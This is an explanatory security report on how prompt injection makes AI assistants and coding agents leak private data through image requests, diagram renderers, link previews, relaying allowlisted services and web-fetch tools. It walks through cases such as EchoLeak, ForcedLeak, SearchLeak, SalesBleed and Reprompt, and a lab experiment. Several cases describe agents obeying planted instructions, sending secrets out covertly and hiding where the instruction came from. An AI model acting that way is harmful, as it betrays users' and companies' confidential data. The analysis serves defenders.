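Like Markdown, text descriptions of diagrams can make a chat window fetch an image. Many assistants use separate software, called a renderer, to draw diagrams from short descriptions. Mermaid, a popular renderer, lets these descriptions include images.

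Rehberger noticed that the code editor Cursor displayed Mermaid diagrams and loaded the images in them without asking the user. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes how he used this to leak API keys and the notes that Cursor keeps about its user between sessions. Only the finished diagram appeared in the chat, so the user had no chance to see the data being sent. He reported the flaw on 30 June 2025, and Cursor's developers resolved it within a week and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July.

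Researchers found ways to bypass that fix even in version 1.6, so a second official entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-61589 Detail*, followed in October 2025. Cursor blocked these bypasses in version 1.7.

Such fixes can miss something, as a similar problem in Open WebUI, a chat program that people install on their own servers, shows. Its chart renderer, Vega, could load outside resources in two ways, first while it prepared the chart's data and again when the browser displayed pictures in the finished chart. A filter that cleaned the finished chart did not stop the second, because the picture's address was a valid part of the image file. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3651* (2026) traces the fault to the assumption that a chart description could be trusted, when anyone who could influence the chat might have written it.

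Open WebUI's developers fixed both routes in version 0.11.0 by restricting the chart renderer to data in the chart's own description and resources from the same site. This flaw was less severe than Cursor's in some respects. The victim had to open the message, and the advisory describes how an attacker could use a browser to probe internal systems but doesn't describe an agent leaking its context.

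Diagrams in Microsoft 365 Copilot's answers could also leak data, as BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* reported in October 2025. The researcher Adam Logue planted an instruction in an Excel file that led Copilot to draw a diagram with a fake login button, whose link contained recent emails from the user's company. Unlike a picture, the button sent nothing until the user clicked it. Microsoft removed the ability to interact with such content in diagrams, according to daily.dev.

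Filtering markdown images covers only one syntax, and each new renderer needs its own filter. Restricting image requests is more reliable. A content security policy, for instance, applies to every image on a web page, whether markdown, Mermaid or Vega triggered the request. It still depends on a complete and sensible list of approved sites.

Official severity scores don't help much in comparing these flaws. The CVE Program's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) gives the first Cursor flaw 4.4 out of 10, while CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the Codex flaw 6.5. Both attacks use planted text and an automatic image request, and both scores are based on a serious loss of confidential data. They differ because the Cursor score is based on a complex attack by someone who already has high privileges, while the Codex score is based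 on an easy attack by an outsider that requires some action by the user.

### Whose fault is a leaked image request?

Sourcegraph and the developers of Continue and Cursor treated the reports as urgent. Microsoft and Google have sometimes declined to call similar findings vulnerabilities.

Checkmarx reported in October 2025 that Microsoft's Copilot Chat could leak an API key from a developer's environment through an image. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. It replied that the attack required several actions that are not part of the default setup, did not work reliably across environments, and triggered warnings. Microsoft also assumes that developers review and trust the code they choose to run. It passed the report to its engineers so they could make the behaviour clearer to users.

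The argument about trust is reasonable when a developer opens a stranger's project despite a warning. It fits Checkmarx's scenario less well, because the agent there only had to read an online article that the attacker controlled, and a developer can hardly review every page an agent reads. Checkmarx concedes that getting an agent to read such an article can be difficult.

Google's Gemini assistant already blocks outside images, so Checkmarx could only report that it still shows links, which leak data if the user clicks them. Google closed the report after four days, saying a fix was infeasible and the risk was too small to track as a security bug.

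The longest dispute concerns Antigravity, a code editor that Google released in November 2025 and built on code licensed from the makers of Windsurf, another AI code editor. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, and he found that Antigravity had inherited them. His Embrace The Red post, *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, describes how the agent, when asked to explain a source file with a planted instruction, read the project's secrets and leaked them through an image.

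A researcher known as P1njc70r had reported the image problem a few days earlier. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) quotes P1njc70r as saying that Google "flagged my report as intended behavior". Within about a week, Google was listing data theft through planted instructions as a known issue, which made further reports ineligible for a reward, but it also said it was working on fixes. In the listing, reproduced in a discussion thread on Brian Lovin's site, Google acknowledged that the agent is careful with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement", and that it can put their contents into URLs that it displays in markdown.

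The change from "intended behaviour" to "known issue" matters because only the second label commits Google to a repair. The "known issue" label can still discourage useful reports. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (deadbits, 2025) describes its author's report to Google about planted text that triggered the agent's tools. Google replied that this was expected or already known, but the entry it pointed to was about image addresses, a different problem.

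Until a fix arrives, Google relies partly on warning users, an approach that PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes as a disclaimer about existing risks. The warning lets developers keep important credentials away from the tool, as Willison also advises, but it doesn't help them recognise an attack.

Antigravity still loaded outside images in June 2026. Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, published by the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, got it to leak an API key from a developer's machine through an image. They found that vendors often excuse this kind of flaw because they assume a person will notice something wrong before any damage is done. In their test, Antigravity asked for approval to create a "visual debug token" but showed neither the command nor the destination, so the user could not tell what they were approving. Antigravity lacked an approval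 prompt showing the actual command and address, and a restriction on outside images.

Google released Antigravity 2.1.1 five days after that publication. A respondent to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* says the update included security fixes for the agent. In strict mode, Antigravity now asks before it opens certain sensitive folders, which reduces what an attacker can reach, much like requiring approval for file access in Cline. The reply doesn't mention images, so it is unclear whether the update changed how the chat loads them.

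Ordinary software can stop a chat window from loading pictures from unknown sites, even though vendors are right that nobody can guarantee a model will ignore planted text. Google had already made this safer choice in Gemini. Rehberger considers the Antigravity flaws relatively simple to fix, and Continue's one-day repair supports that, at least for images. Users also cannot reasonably accept a risk from a request that the product never shows them.

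A vendor that appears to have refused a report may not have seen it. Bugcrowd, which screens such reports for OpenAI, closed the first report about OpenAI's log viewer as "not applicable" in December 2025, after four rounds of follow-up questions. OpenAI had not seen the report. It reopened the case on 22 January 2026, after PromptArmor had published it.

Under a stricter policy on images, answers lose pictures that some users want. OpenAI leaves part of this choice to its customers through *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting. When it is on, ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web, though users can still upload and generate pictures. OpenAI recommends the setting only to people and organisations with sensitive data. The setting does not affect network access in Codex.

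## How image restrictions failed in deployed assistants

Many products load outside images only from a list of approved sites. In five cases published between June 2025 and September 2026, researchers got private data out of assistants that already restricted outside images or links.

| Case | Made public | How the instruction got in | Data at risk | Why the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Email | Emails and files the user can open | An approved Teams service fetched outside addresses |
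| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | Public web form | Customer records | An approved domain had expired and was for sale |
| Superhuman | January 2026 | Email | Other emails in the inbox | An approved Google domain also accepted submitted data |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2026 | Link to Copilot's own search page | Emails, calendar and files | Images loaded before the clean-up, and an approved Bing service fetched outside addresses |
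| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce | September 2026 | Public web form | Customer records | The link check misread some addresses |

A product can restrict images at two points. An output filter removes links and images from the model's text before the chat window displays it. A content security policy takes effect later, when the browser is about to request an image.

The filter has to recognise every way of writing a link, and markdown and HTML allow many. A browser policy avoids this problem because the browser checks the address it is about to request. But such a policy usually approves whole sites, regardless of what they do with the requests.

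### An approved service that fetched other addresses

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files they can open and adding relevant passages to its context. To carry out the EchoLeak attack, an outsider therefore only had to send the employee an email. The employee didn't have to open it, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the safeguards that failed.

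The first was a classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming content. It did not flag the researchers' email, which was worded like an ordinary business request to a human recipient. The email also got Copilot to leave the email out of its answer, so the user had no sign of where the instruction had come from.

An output filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answer caught the most common markdown link syntax but missed another valid one. At this stage the attack still needed the user to click the link. An image would have made the click unnecessary, but the content security policy blocked images from the attacker's site.

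The researchers bypassed the policy using an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses to prepare previews. The user's browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data. The policy didn't block this because the browser never contacted an unapproved site.

Three safeguards in a row can be weaker than they look, because an attacker can work on one at a time and keep whatever gets past it. If each independently stopped 90 per cent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand would get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001), but that figure holds only for attacks picked at random. Reddy and Gujral's timeline suggests that Aim Security's researchers worked on the safeguards one at a time. They first got past the classifier and the link filter, then studied the list of approved sites, and looked at Microsoft's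 SharePoint before they settled on Teams.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and deployed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

EchoLeak is notable because it got past several safeguards that Microsoft had put in place against exactly this kind of theft. Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. Rehberger had already got data out of Bing Chat through an image in 2023, and neither attack has a known victim outside the researchers' own tests.

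### Approved domains that outsiders could buy or write to

Aim Security warned in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) that other assistants that retrieve documents might have the same weakness. Three months after EchoLeak became public, the security firm Noma published ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of their customers.

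The instruction came in through Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that turns an entry in a public web form into a record of a potential customer, or lead. The description field alone holds about 42,000 characters, more than enough for an instruction. The instruction had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. The agent then collected the email addresses of other leads and put them into an image URL.

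Salesforce's content security policy blocked images from unapproved sites. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison attributes the leak of customer data to a domain that stayed on the approved list after its registration expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain, and the data appeared in their server's log.

The user's browser requested the image directly from a server that the researchers controlled, without a Microsoft-style relay. The policy worked as written, but the list of approved domains was poorly maintained. Approving a domain means trusting whoever currently owns it, and the owner can change without anyone editing the list.

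ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce began enforcing a new control on links on 8 September, 42 days after the report. Noma published its findings on 25 September. The published accounts describe only Noma's demonstration. The domain was still for sale when Noma found it, so it seems unlikely that an attacker had been using it, although someone could have held it earlier and let it lapse.

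In a statement to The Hacker News (2025), Ravia described ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. The description fits the attack's overall path from a stranger's text to an image request, but it fits the failed control less well, because a company could check every service on its list for relays and still miss an expired domain.

Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, had a different weakness in its image policy. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that when a user asked the assistant to summarise recent messages, a hostile email among them could make it put the contents of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, into an image address on an approved Google domain.

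That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can record data contained in a request. The attacker only had to create a form and read the entries stored on the approved site. Google owned the domain throughout, and its servers did not have to forward the data to anyone. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

### Images that loaded before the clean-up

SearchLeak began when an employee clicked a link to the real search page of Copilot's business version. The link contained a search request, which Copilot treated as an instruction and carried out, although the employee had typed nothing (Varonis, *SearchLeak*, 2026).

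Copilot therefore received the attacker's words as if they came from the user, much as OpenClaw received strangers' group messages labeled as its owner's. A classifier that checks emails and documents for planted instructions would probably have missed these, because they didn't arrive in an email or a document. Tools that look for phishing links also had little reason to flag the link, since it led to a genuine Microsoft site.

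Varonis had already found this entry point in the consumer version of Copilot, which it used in an attack called Reprompt. Its researchers expected stronger safeguards in the business version and were surprised that the entry point still worked there.

Copilot's search has the same access as the employee who uses it. Varonis lists emails, meeting details and files such as salary information and acquisition plans among the data at risk. In the demonstration, the researchers took only the subject line of an email. Even that can do harm, because many services put one-time security codes there, and a stolen code may help an attacker get into another account.

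Microsoft had a safeguard against images in Copilot's answers. Its software marked the finished answer as code, which makes a browser show image markup as plain text instead of loading the image. But Copilot displays an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing, so the browser requested the image before the software had marked the answer as code. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two steps happens first.

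The remaining obstacle was the content security policy, which would have blocked an image from the attacker's site but allowed all of Bing's addresses. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches the picture from the address in the request, so when the browser contacted Bing, Bing's server contacted the attacker's. A year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, private data was again reaching an outsider through one of its approved services.

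Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three faults. Without the instruction in the link, the attacker could not have put an image into the answer. If the clean-up had run in time, the browser would have shown the image as text. And if the request had not gone through Bing, the policy would have blocked it. Microsoft could therefore have stopped this attack by fixing any one fault, so the fact that it no longer works doesn't show that Microsoft fixed all three.

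ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers at the beginning of June 2026 and that nobody had observed a real attack. Varonis published its account on 15 June but does not say when it told Microsoft. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw at 7.5, one point above Microsoft's own 6.5. Both scores are well below the 9.3 for EchoLeak, although the two attacks could reach much the same data.

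### A link check that misread addresses

After ForcedLeak, Salesforce corrected its list of approved image sites and introduced a control called Trusted URLs. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* describes how the control works in Agentforce's chat window in the Salesforce web app. Before the window displays an answer, software replaces every unapproved web address with a notice of its removal.

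The check covers ordinary links and URLs in HTML and CSS as well as markdown images, so it can also stop an attacker from showing the user a link to a fake login page, which an image policy can't do.

On 24 September 2026, almost exactly a year after the ForcedLeak disclosure, the security firm Zenity published SalesBleed. The instruction again came through a Web-to-Lead form. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the Trusted URLs check mishandled certain domain endings and character sequences, so some unapproved addresses stayed in the answer.

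In Zenity's test setup, the agent could read records of existing customers as well as leads, so a stranger who filled in a form could obtain the names of a company's customers and the sizes of its deals. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, quotes Zenity's warning that an attacker could have requested anything else the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes contacts.

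Poireault reports that the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into the numerical address of a server. A browser has to look up an unfamiliar name before it can contact the site, and the query normally reaches a server run for the domain's owner. If the name contains private data, the owner can read that data from the query, even if the browser never loads anything from the site.

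Antipov instead describes an image request that reached the attacker's server. The two accounts are compatible, because a browser looks up a new site's name before loading an image from it. A control that only blocks the image from loading may therefore come too late if the lookup has already happened.

Agentforce could tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content even though the request had already gone out. An employee who saw this message would have had good reason to think the data was safe. Antipov compares this case with Kiro, where data could reach an attacker before the user had pressed the button to allow it.

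The planted lead also stayed in the company's records after the first attempt, so the instruction could still work whenever an employee asked Agentforce about the lead.

Zenity found that link previews in Slack were a second way for data to leak automatically. It also found that Agentforce could reply in a Slack thread without asking the user or showing who had started the action. An outsider could have used this to make a company's own agent post phishing messages to its staff.

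Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. According to Poireault, Salesforce fixed the link check on 18 August, and Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. On 20 August, Zenity confirmed that Slack messages now showed who was responsible for them. By 21 September, it had verified the remaining fixes, including a default requirement that users approve sensitive actions in Slack.

In *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, 三村 (2026) found no known exploitation of SalesBleed in public material and noted that it has no entry in the CVE catalogue of software flaws. SalesBleed needed no click and exposed customer records, but anyone who counts such leaks from the catalogue alone will miss it.

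### What approving a domain lets through

A list of approved domains is meant to limit where data can go, but in four of the five cases it included a site that could forward the data elsewhere or store it for the attacker. Approving a domain in effect approves everything it can relay or store for as long as it stays on the list, even if its owner changes.

For a list of approved sites, the places that can receive data are therefore

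the approved sites + every address their services will contact on request + every place on those sites that an outsider can read.

An allowlist that includes Teams and Bing can let requests reach practically any site on the internet, because those services can relay them. An administrator might recognise every name on a list of ten domains and still not realise that it allows this.

The problem is worse at large companies, which run many services under one domain. Bing's image search and the Teams preview service both worked as intended, and both have good reason to fetch outside pages. Each became dangerous only when a different product's policy allowed images from it. The people who maintain that policy may not know what every team behind the domain has built, and a new feature can make a previously safe entry unsafe.

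SalesBleed is an exception because the failed check misread unapproved addresses. This failure is closer to that of the link filter in EchoLeak, which also missed some valid ways of writing an address. As with file parsers and Office, one component checks the text, but another interprets it differently and acts on that interpretation.

Broad allowlist entries increase the risk. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, an administrator can approve a domain with all its subdomains, and the approval applies to the whole organisation, not just its agents. If the list serves several purposes, an entry added for an ordinary web page may also widen what an agent can display.

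PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers not to approve whole groups of sites that host user content, and to allow images from a trusted site only where they need them. The Superhuman case supports this advice, since a Google domain looks trustworthy but outsiders can use it to collect data. Varonis recommends checking approved lists for any service that fetches user-supplied URLs. Neither measure would have caught the expired Salesforce domain, so someone also has to track domain renewals.

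A company can narrow an allowlist entry from a whole site to a particular folder or file, which would exclude most unrelated services. OpenAI goes further for some requests and checks the exact address instead of the domain. The weakness affects uploaded files as well as images, as an allowlist failure in Anthropic's Claude Cowork showed.

Data that leaves through an approved site is also hard to notice. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, a company that monitored its own network would have seen employees' browsers contacting Microsoft, as they routinely do. Microsoft's servers sent the request to the attacker, where the company could not see it. The lack of known attacks is therefore only moderate evidence that none took place. Microsoft could have looked for them more easily than its customers could, provided it kept suitable records of what Teams and Bing had fetched.

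### Which repairs removed the cause

Some of the repairs blocked only the attack that researchers had demonstrated. Salesforce took back control of the expired domain, which stopped anyone else from using it but did nothing about other domains that might expire later. Salesforce also reviewed the whole list, which could catch every bad entry that existed at the time. To prevent a repeat, it would have to keep reviewing the list or automatically drop domains it no longer owns.

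Trusted URLs was a more fundamental repair. Willison describes it as a way to keep the agent from producing any links to untrusted domains. It doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, and it covers several ways of displaying an address. SalesBleed exposed a fault in how Salesforce had built the check, but that doesn't discredit the idea. The August repair should hold up much better if it interprets addresses by the same rules as the browser than if it only recognises the forms Zenity reported.

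While the new approval step in Slack is on, a planted instruction alone can't make the agent carry out the sensitive Slack actions the step covers. The user can still approve a harmful message by mistake, especially if it looks like a normal reply.

Reddy and Gujral write that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began removing some links and embedded images from outside content before Copilot read it, and reportedly let customers exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work. An assistant that never reads a stranger's email can't follow an instruction in it, so the second measure removes the cause for companies that can work with that restriction. Neither measure would have stopped SearchLeak, in which the instruction came in through a link.

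Microsoft's outbound fixes seem to have addressed individual routes. EchoLeak used Teams as a relay in 2025, and SearchLeak used Bing in June 2026. In one of the three ReLeak attacks, published that December, the browser again sent data to the attacker through Bing when it loaded an image, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), a Brazilian article based on BleepingComputer's reporting. Either the SearchLeak fix had left Bing usable as a relay, or the researchers had found another Bing function that could serve as one. In either case, an approved service would still contact any address it received, and Microsoft had not removed that underlying weakness.

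Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the ReLeak researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their employer, Cato Networks, has an interest in this view because it sells protection against such attacks, but the record supports it, at least for images. In 18 months, researchers published three attacks on the same assistant in which a Microsoft service passed an image request on to an outsider. Zenity makes a similar point about the whole industry and traces the method to Rehberger's 2023 demonstration on Bing Chat.

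For the timing fault in SearchLeak, Varonis recommends cleaning each part of an answer as the browser displays it. This would prevent all faults of this kind, because no uncleaned text would reach the screen. It would also help any other product that shows answers while the model is still writing them, as most chat assistants do.

None of the outbound repairs stops someone from using a public form to put instructions into a company's records. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after ForcedLeak and before SalesBleed, Capsule Security used such forms to get data out of both Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches. The entry, which an AI system wrote, treats the flaws as exploited in practice, but it describes their discovery by security researchers.

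PromptArmor also recommends a Salesforce setting that replaces sensitive details, such as names, email addresses and company names, with placeholders before the text reaches the model. This limits the damage from a leak through any channel, because the model can't reveal values it never received. But the model can't use those values either, so the setting is a poor fit for an agent whose job is to look up customers and write to them.

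The surest fix, used in Google's Gemini, is to load no images from addresses the model can choose. A product can still show pictures it has created and stored itself. An assistant that reads company email or customer records loses little without web images, since most questions about an inbox or a sales lead don't need a picture in the answer.

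## Links, link previews and web requests made by the agent

An assistant that never loads outside images can still write a link, and a link's address can carry the same private data as an image's. The data leaves only when some component requests the address. Three components commonly do this, each at a different moment:

| What makes the request | When | Where a control can stop it |
|---|---|---|
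| The user's browser | When the user clicks the link | In the chat window, before the page opens |
| The messaging app's server | When the agent's message arrives | In the preview settings |
| The agent's web tool | When the model calls the tool | In the tool or the network around it |

### Links that need a click

When a leak depends on the user clicking a link, the user has a chance to stop it, but often a poor one. The visible text of a markdown link can differ from its address, and users have little reason to distrust an answer they asked for. In the Copilot attack that Adam Logue reported, the link looked like a login button.

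When OpenAI's software can't verify a link, ChatGPT shows a warning that the link may share data from the conversation with another site. The user can see the address and choose to copy or open it. OpenAI tries to keep these warnings rare because frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking, so the software has to clear most ordinary links automatically.

A "one-click" attack can also start with the click, as in SearchLeak. Copilot collected the private data only after the employee clicked, so the employee could not have seen it in the link. Severity scores count this click as user interaction, just like a click on a link that already contains the data, which probably makes such attacks look less dangerous than they are.

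### How previews remove the click

By default, Slack builds a preview for every link that a user or an app posts. In August 2024, Rehberger warned in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Embrace The Red) that Slack could request a link posted by a chatbot before anyone clicked it.

Rehberger posted a link to his own site, and the site's log recorded a visit from Slack's preview software. The request comes from Slack, so a content security policy can't block it and an employer who monitors the company network won't see it. Willison (2024) noted that Discord fetches previews too.

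Rehberger wrote for developers of Slack apps, who could turn off previews in their own code. By February 2026, many people were using ready-made agents such as OpenClaw through messaging apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* warned that OpenClaw's default Telegram settings exposed users to the same leak. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a test site's log recorded a name and an API key that the agent had put into a link.

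Telegram made the request in this case, and the missing control was a default that turns off link previews for the agent's messages. OpenClaw has a setting to turn them off, but it protects only users who know about it and change it.

PromptArmor also set up a website where people can test their own combination of agent and messaging app. The site shows which preview software visited and what data came with the request. Users choose what to test and report, so the results can prove that a particular combination leaks but can't show how common such leaks are.

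Developers of agents and of messaging apps share the responsibility, because an agent's developer can turn off previews only if the app offers a setting for it. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to offer the setting for individual chats and channels, so that a company could turn off previews where an agent posts and keep them in conversations between people. Without a preview, a user loses only a title and a picture, which seems a minor loss. Yet Agentforce could still leak data through previews in Slack when Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, nearly two years after Rehberger's warning.

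Turning off previews doesn't remove the link. The user can still click it, so the leak goes back to needing one click.

### The *Silent Egress* experiment

Link previews can also bring hostile instructions into an agent's context. When a user mentions a link, some agents automatically fetch the page's title, description and text and add them to the context, even if the user did not ask about the page. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an instruction planted in such a preview could make an agent send out private data through its own web tool.

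The researchers, who work at eBay, ran everything locally. They built a simple agent around Qwen2.5 7B, a small openly published model. One server supplied the attacker's web pages, and another recorded any requests the agent sent to the attacker. The agent's context contained secret data, and the user always asked it to summarise a page.

The researchers put the instruction in one of four places: the page's title, its description, its main text or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through a series of redirects. They instructed the agent to send the secret either in one request or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

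An attack counted as successful if at least one request reached the attacker's server. This happened in 423 runs (88.1 per cent). The paper's summary gives the probability as about 0.89, which matches the rate in the runs with redirects (213 of 240). In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, private data left only through web requests and the agent's answer looked harmless. Checking the visible answer would therefore have missed about 400 of the 423 leaks.

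A request that reached the server did not always carry the secret. When the instruction asked for a single request, 238 of 240 runs produced one, and the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7 per cent of runs. When it asked for the secret in pieces, 185 of 240 runs produced a request, but the first request contained sensitive data in only 26.3 per cent of runs.

Splitting the data therefore made each request look less suspicious but the attack less reliable. The exact figures for split data are doubtful. The paper reports a leak within the first three requests in 15.8 per cent of runs, which is impossible under its own definition, because any leak in the first request also counts as a leak within the first three.

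The set-up favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, so the model did not have to search for it. The agent's standing instructions only explained how to call tools, and the software passed on the page's text without cleaning it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also call their success rates a lower bound because they used only simple attack texts. These choices push the rate in opposite directions, so the rate for real products could be higher or lower than 88 per cent.

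The researchers tested one small model and suggest that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. Anthropic's browser tests are evidence against this, since Claude Mythos Preview resisted far more attacks than the older Claude Opus 4.6.

The finding about visible answers should apply more widely than the success rate. Any agent that can make a web request before it answers can leak data and then write a good summary. How often the answer reveals the leak will vary, but checking only the answer leaves the request itself unexamined.

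### Which defences worked in the experiment

Lan and colleagues also tested defences against one version of the attack, which put the instruction in the page's main text and the secret in a single request. They tested each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Model tried to send a request | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
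| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Rule against suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive words | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The model followed instructions from web content in two thirds of runs despite a warning never to do so. The tags alone made no difference. The list of approved domains stopped every request even though the model tried to send one in every run.

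The result for approved domains follows from the set-up, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's address outside the list. It still shows the advantage of a deterministic control, since no data left even though the model obeyed the attacker every time. The researchers point out that attackers on real networks may be able to use an approved site that has been compromised or that forwards requests. EchoLeak and SearchLeak used such forwarding to get past image restrictions.

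The result for the rule against suspicious addresses is weaker. The researchers deliberately made the test address obvious, so the rule's perfect score is little evidence that it would catch less obvious ones.

The figures for the two content filters are hard to explain. Both filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the model tries. Yet attempts dropped from 100 per cent to 23.3 per cent with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when such monitoring is on, but they don't describe how the model could have detected the filter. A difference in how they set up or counted these runs seems at least as likely.

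### Antigravity's browser tool

Lan and colleagues tested no commercial products, but security firms have found the same weakness in several. In November 2025, PromptArmor demonstrated it in Google's code editor Antigravity. A developer asked the agent for help with a software integration and pointed it to an online guide that contained a planted instruction. The agent collected code and cloud credentials from the project, then used its browser tool to open a web address containing them.

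Two controls failed. Antigravity's default settings should have stopped the agent from reading the credentials file, but they restricted only the file-reading tool, and the agent used the command line instead. The browser tool had a list of approved sites, but Google's default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests.

The attack required the user to have turned on the browser tools, but PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out without them. A user might have noticed the agent's odd behaviour and stopped it. However, Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background, and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for a review.

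PromptArmor did not report the flaw privately, because Google had already indicated that it knew of such risks. Google's list of known issues also covered data theft through the browser agent.

### Two leaks through Copilot's fetch tool

Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, checked outgoing addresses for private data, but the check covered too little. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that began when a user clicked a link to the real Copilot site. The link contained a request, which Copilot carried out as if the user had typed it. Copilot's fetch tool then contacted the attacker's server.

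The safeguard applied only to the first web request. In a test with a harmless phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the address the first time but sent it the second time. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast.

The attacker's server could reply with further instructions, so nobody could tell from the original link what data the attacker would take. The exchange continued even if the user closed the chat. Varonis used it to request information including the user's location and a summary of the latest conversation.

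According to The Next Web, Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, was not vulnerable to this attack, although SearchLeak later used the same entry point.

The January patch apparently did not stop attackers from using the fetch tool to send data out. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a second attack on Copilot Personal, which also began with a click on a Copilot link. In the tests, Copilot read emails from a connected Gmail account, including one that contained a password. It could then send data to an outside server with the same tool it uses to summarise web pages.

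Such a request looks the same in network monitoring as any other page visit by Copilot. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Varonis found no evidence of real attacks.

Reprompt and CoSnitch both relied on the same two missing controls. Copilot treated text from a link as the user's own request, and its fetch tool could open an address that the model had composed. Patching the first problem blocks one way to inject instructions, but an attacker who finds another can still send data out through the fetch tool. A reliable check on composed addresses would protect the data however the instructions arrived.

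### Rovo and the web-search setting

Atlassian's assistant Rovo works across Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. It can also search connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace. Two security firms independently got private data out of it in 2026.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August, reports that an instruction planted in an uploaded file could make Rovo send Jira tickets and Confluence pages to an outsider. Rovo's tool for opening web pages made the request that carried the data out. Rovo did not check whether the agent had composed the address itself.

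An organisation can turn off web search in Rovo, but this did not prevent the leak because the page-opening tool remained available. An administrator could reasonably have believed that Rovo had no access to outside sites when it still did. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Atlassian's page about the setting does not explain whether it should cover addresses that Rovo composes and fetches.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News considers the term inaccurate because the victim has to give Rovo the file and make a request. PromptArmor's term is defensible if zero-click means no action beyond normal use, since people often upload files they found online. But the attacker has to wait for someone to upload the file, whereas in EchoLeak the attacker could email the instruction to a chosen victim.

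The other attack, described in Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), began with a click on a link to Atlassian's own site. The link filled Rovo's chat with the attacker's instructions, without a warning or a request for confirmation. In the researchers' test, Rovo's research agent, which can browse websites by itself, then sent out Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content with personal data. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its servers on 8 July 2026, paid a $6,000 reward, and had the reporter confirm the fix.

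No published account confirms a fix for the flaw that PromptArmor reported. PromptArmor told Atlassian about it on 23 May, received a case number and followed up twice. On 5 August, four weeks after the RovoBlast repair, it described Rovo as still vulnerable. The Hacker News found no change to that report by 8 August. If PromptArmor's description was up to date, the RovoBlast repair probably blocked only entry through the link, and Rovo could still open composed addresses.

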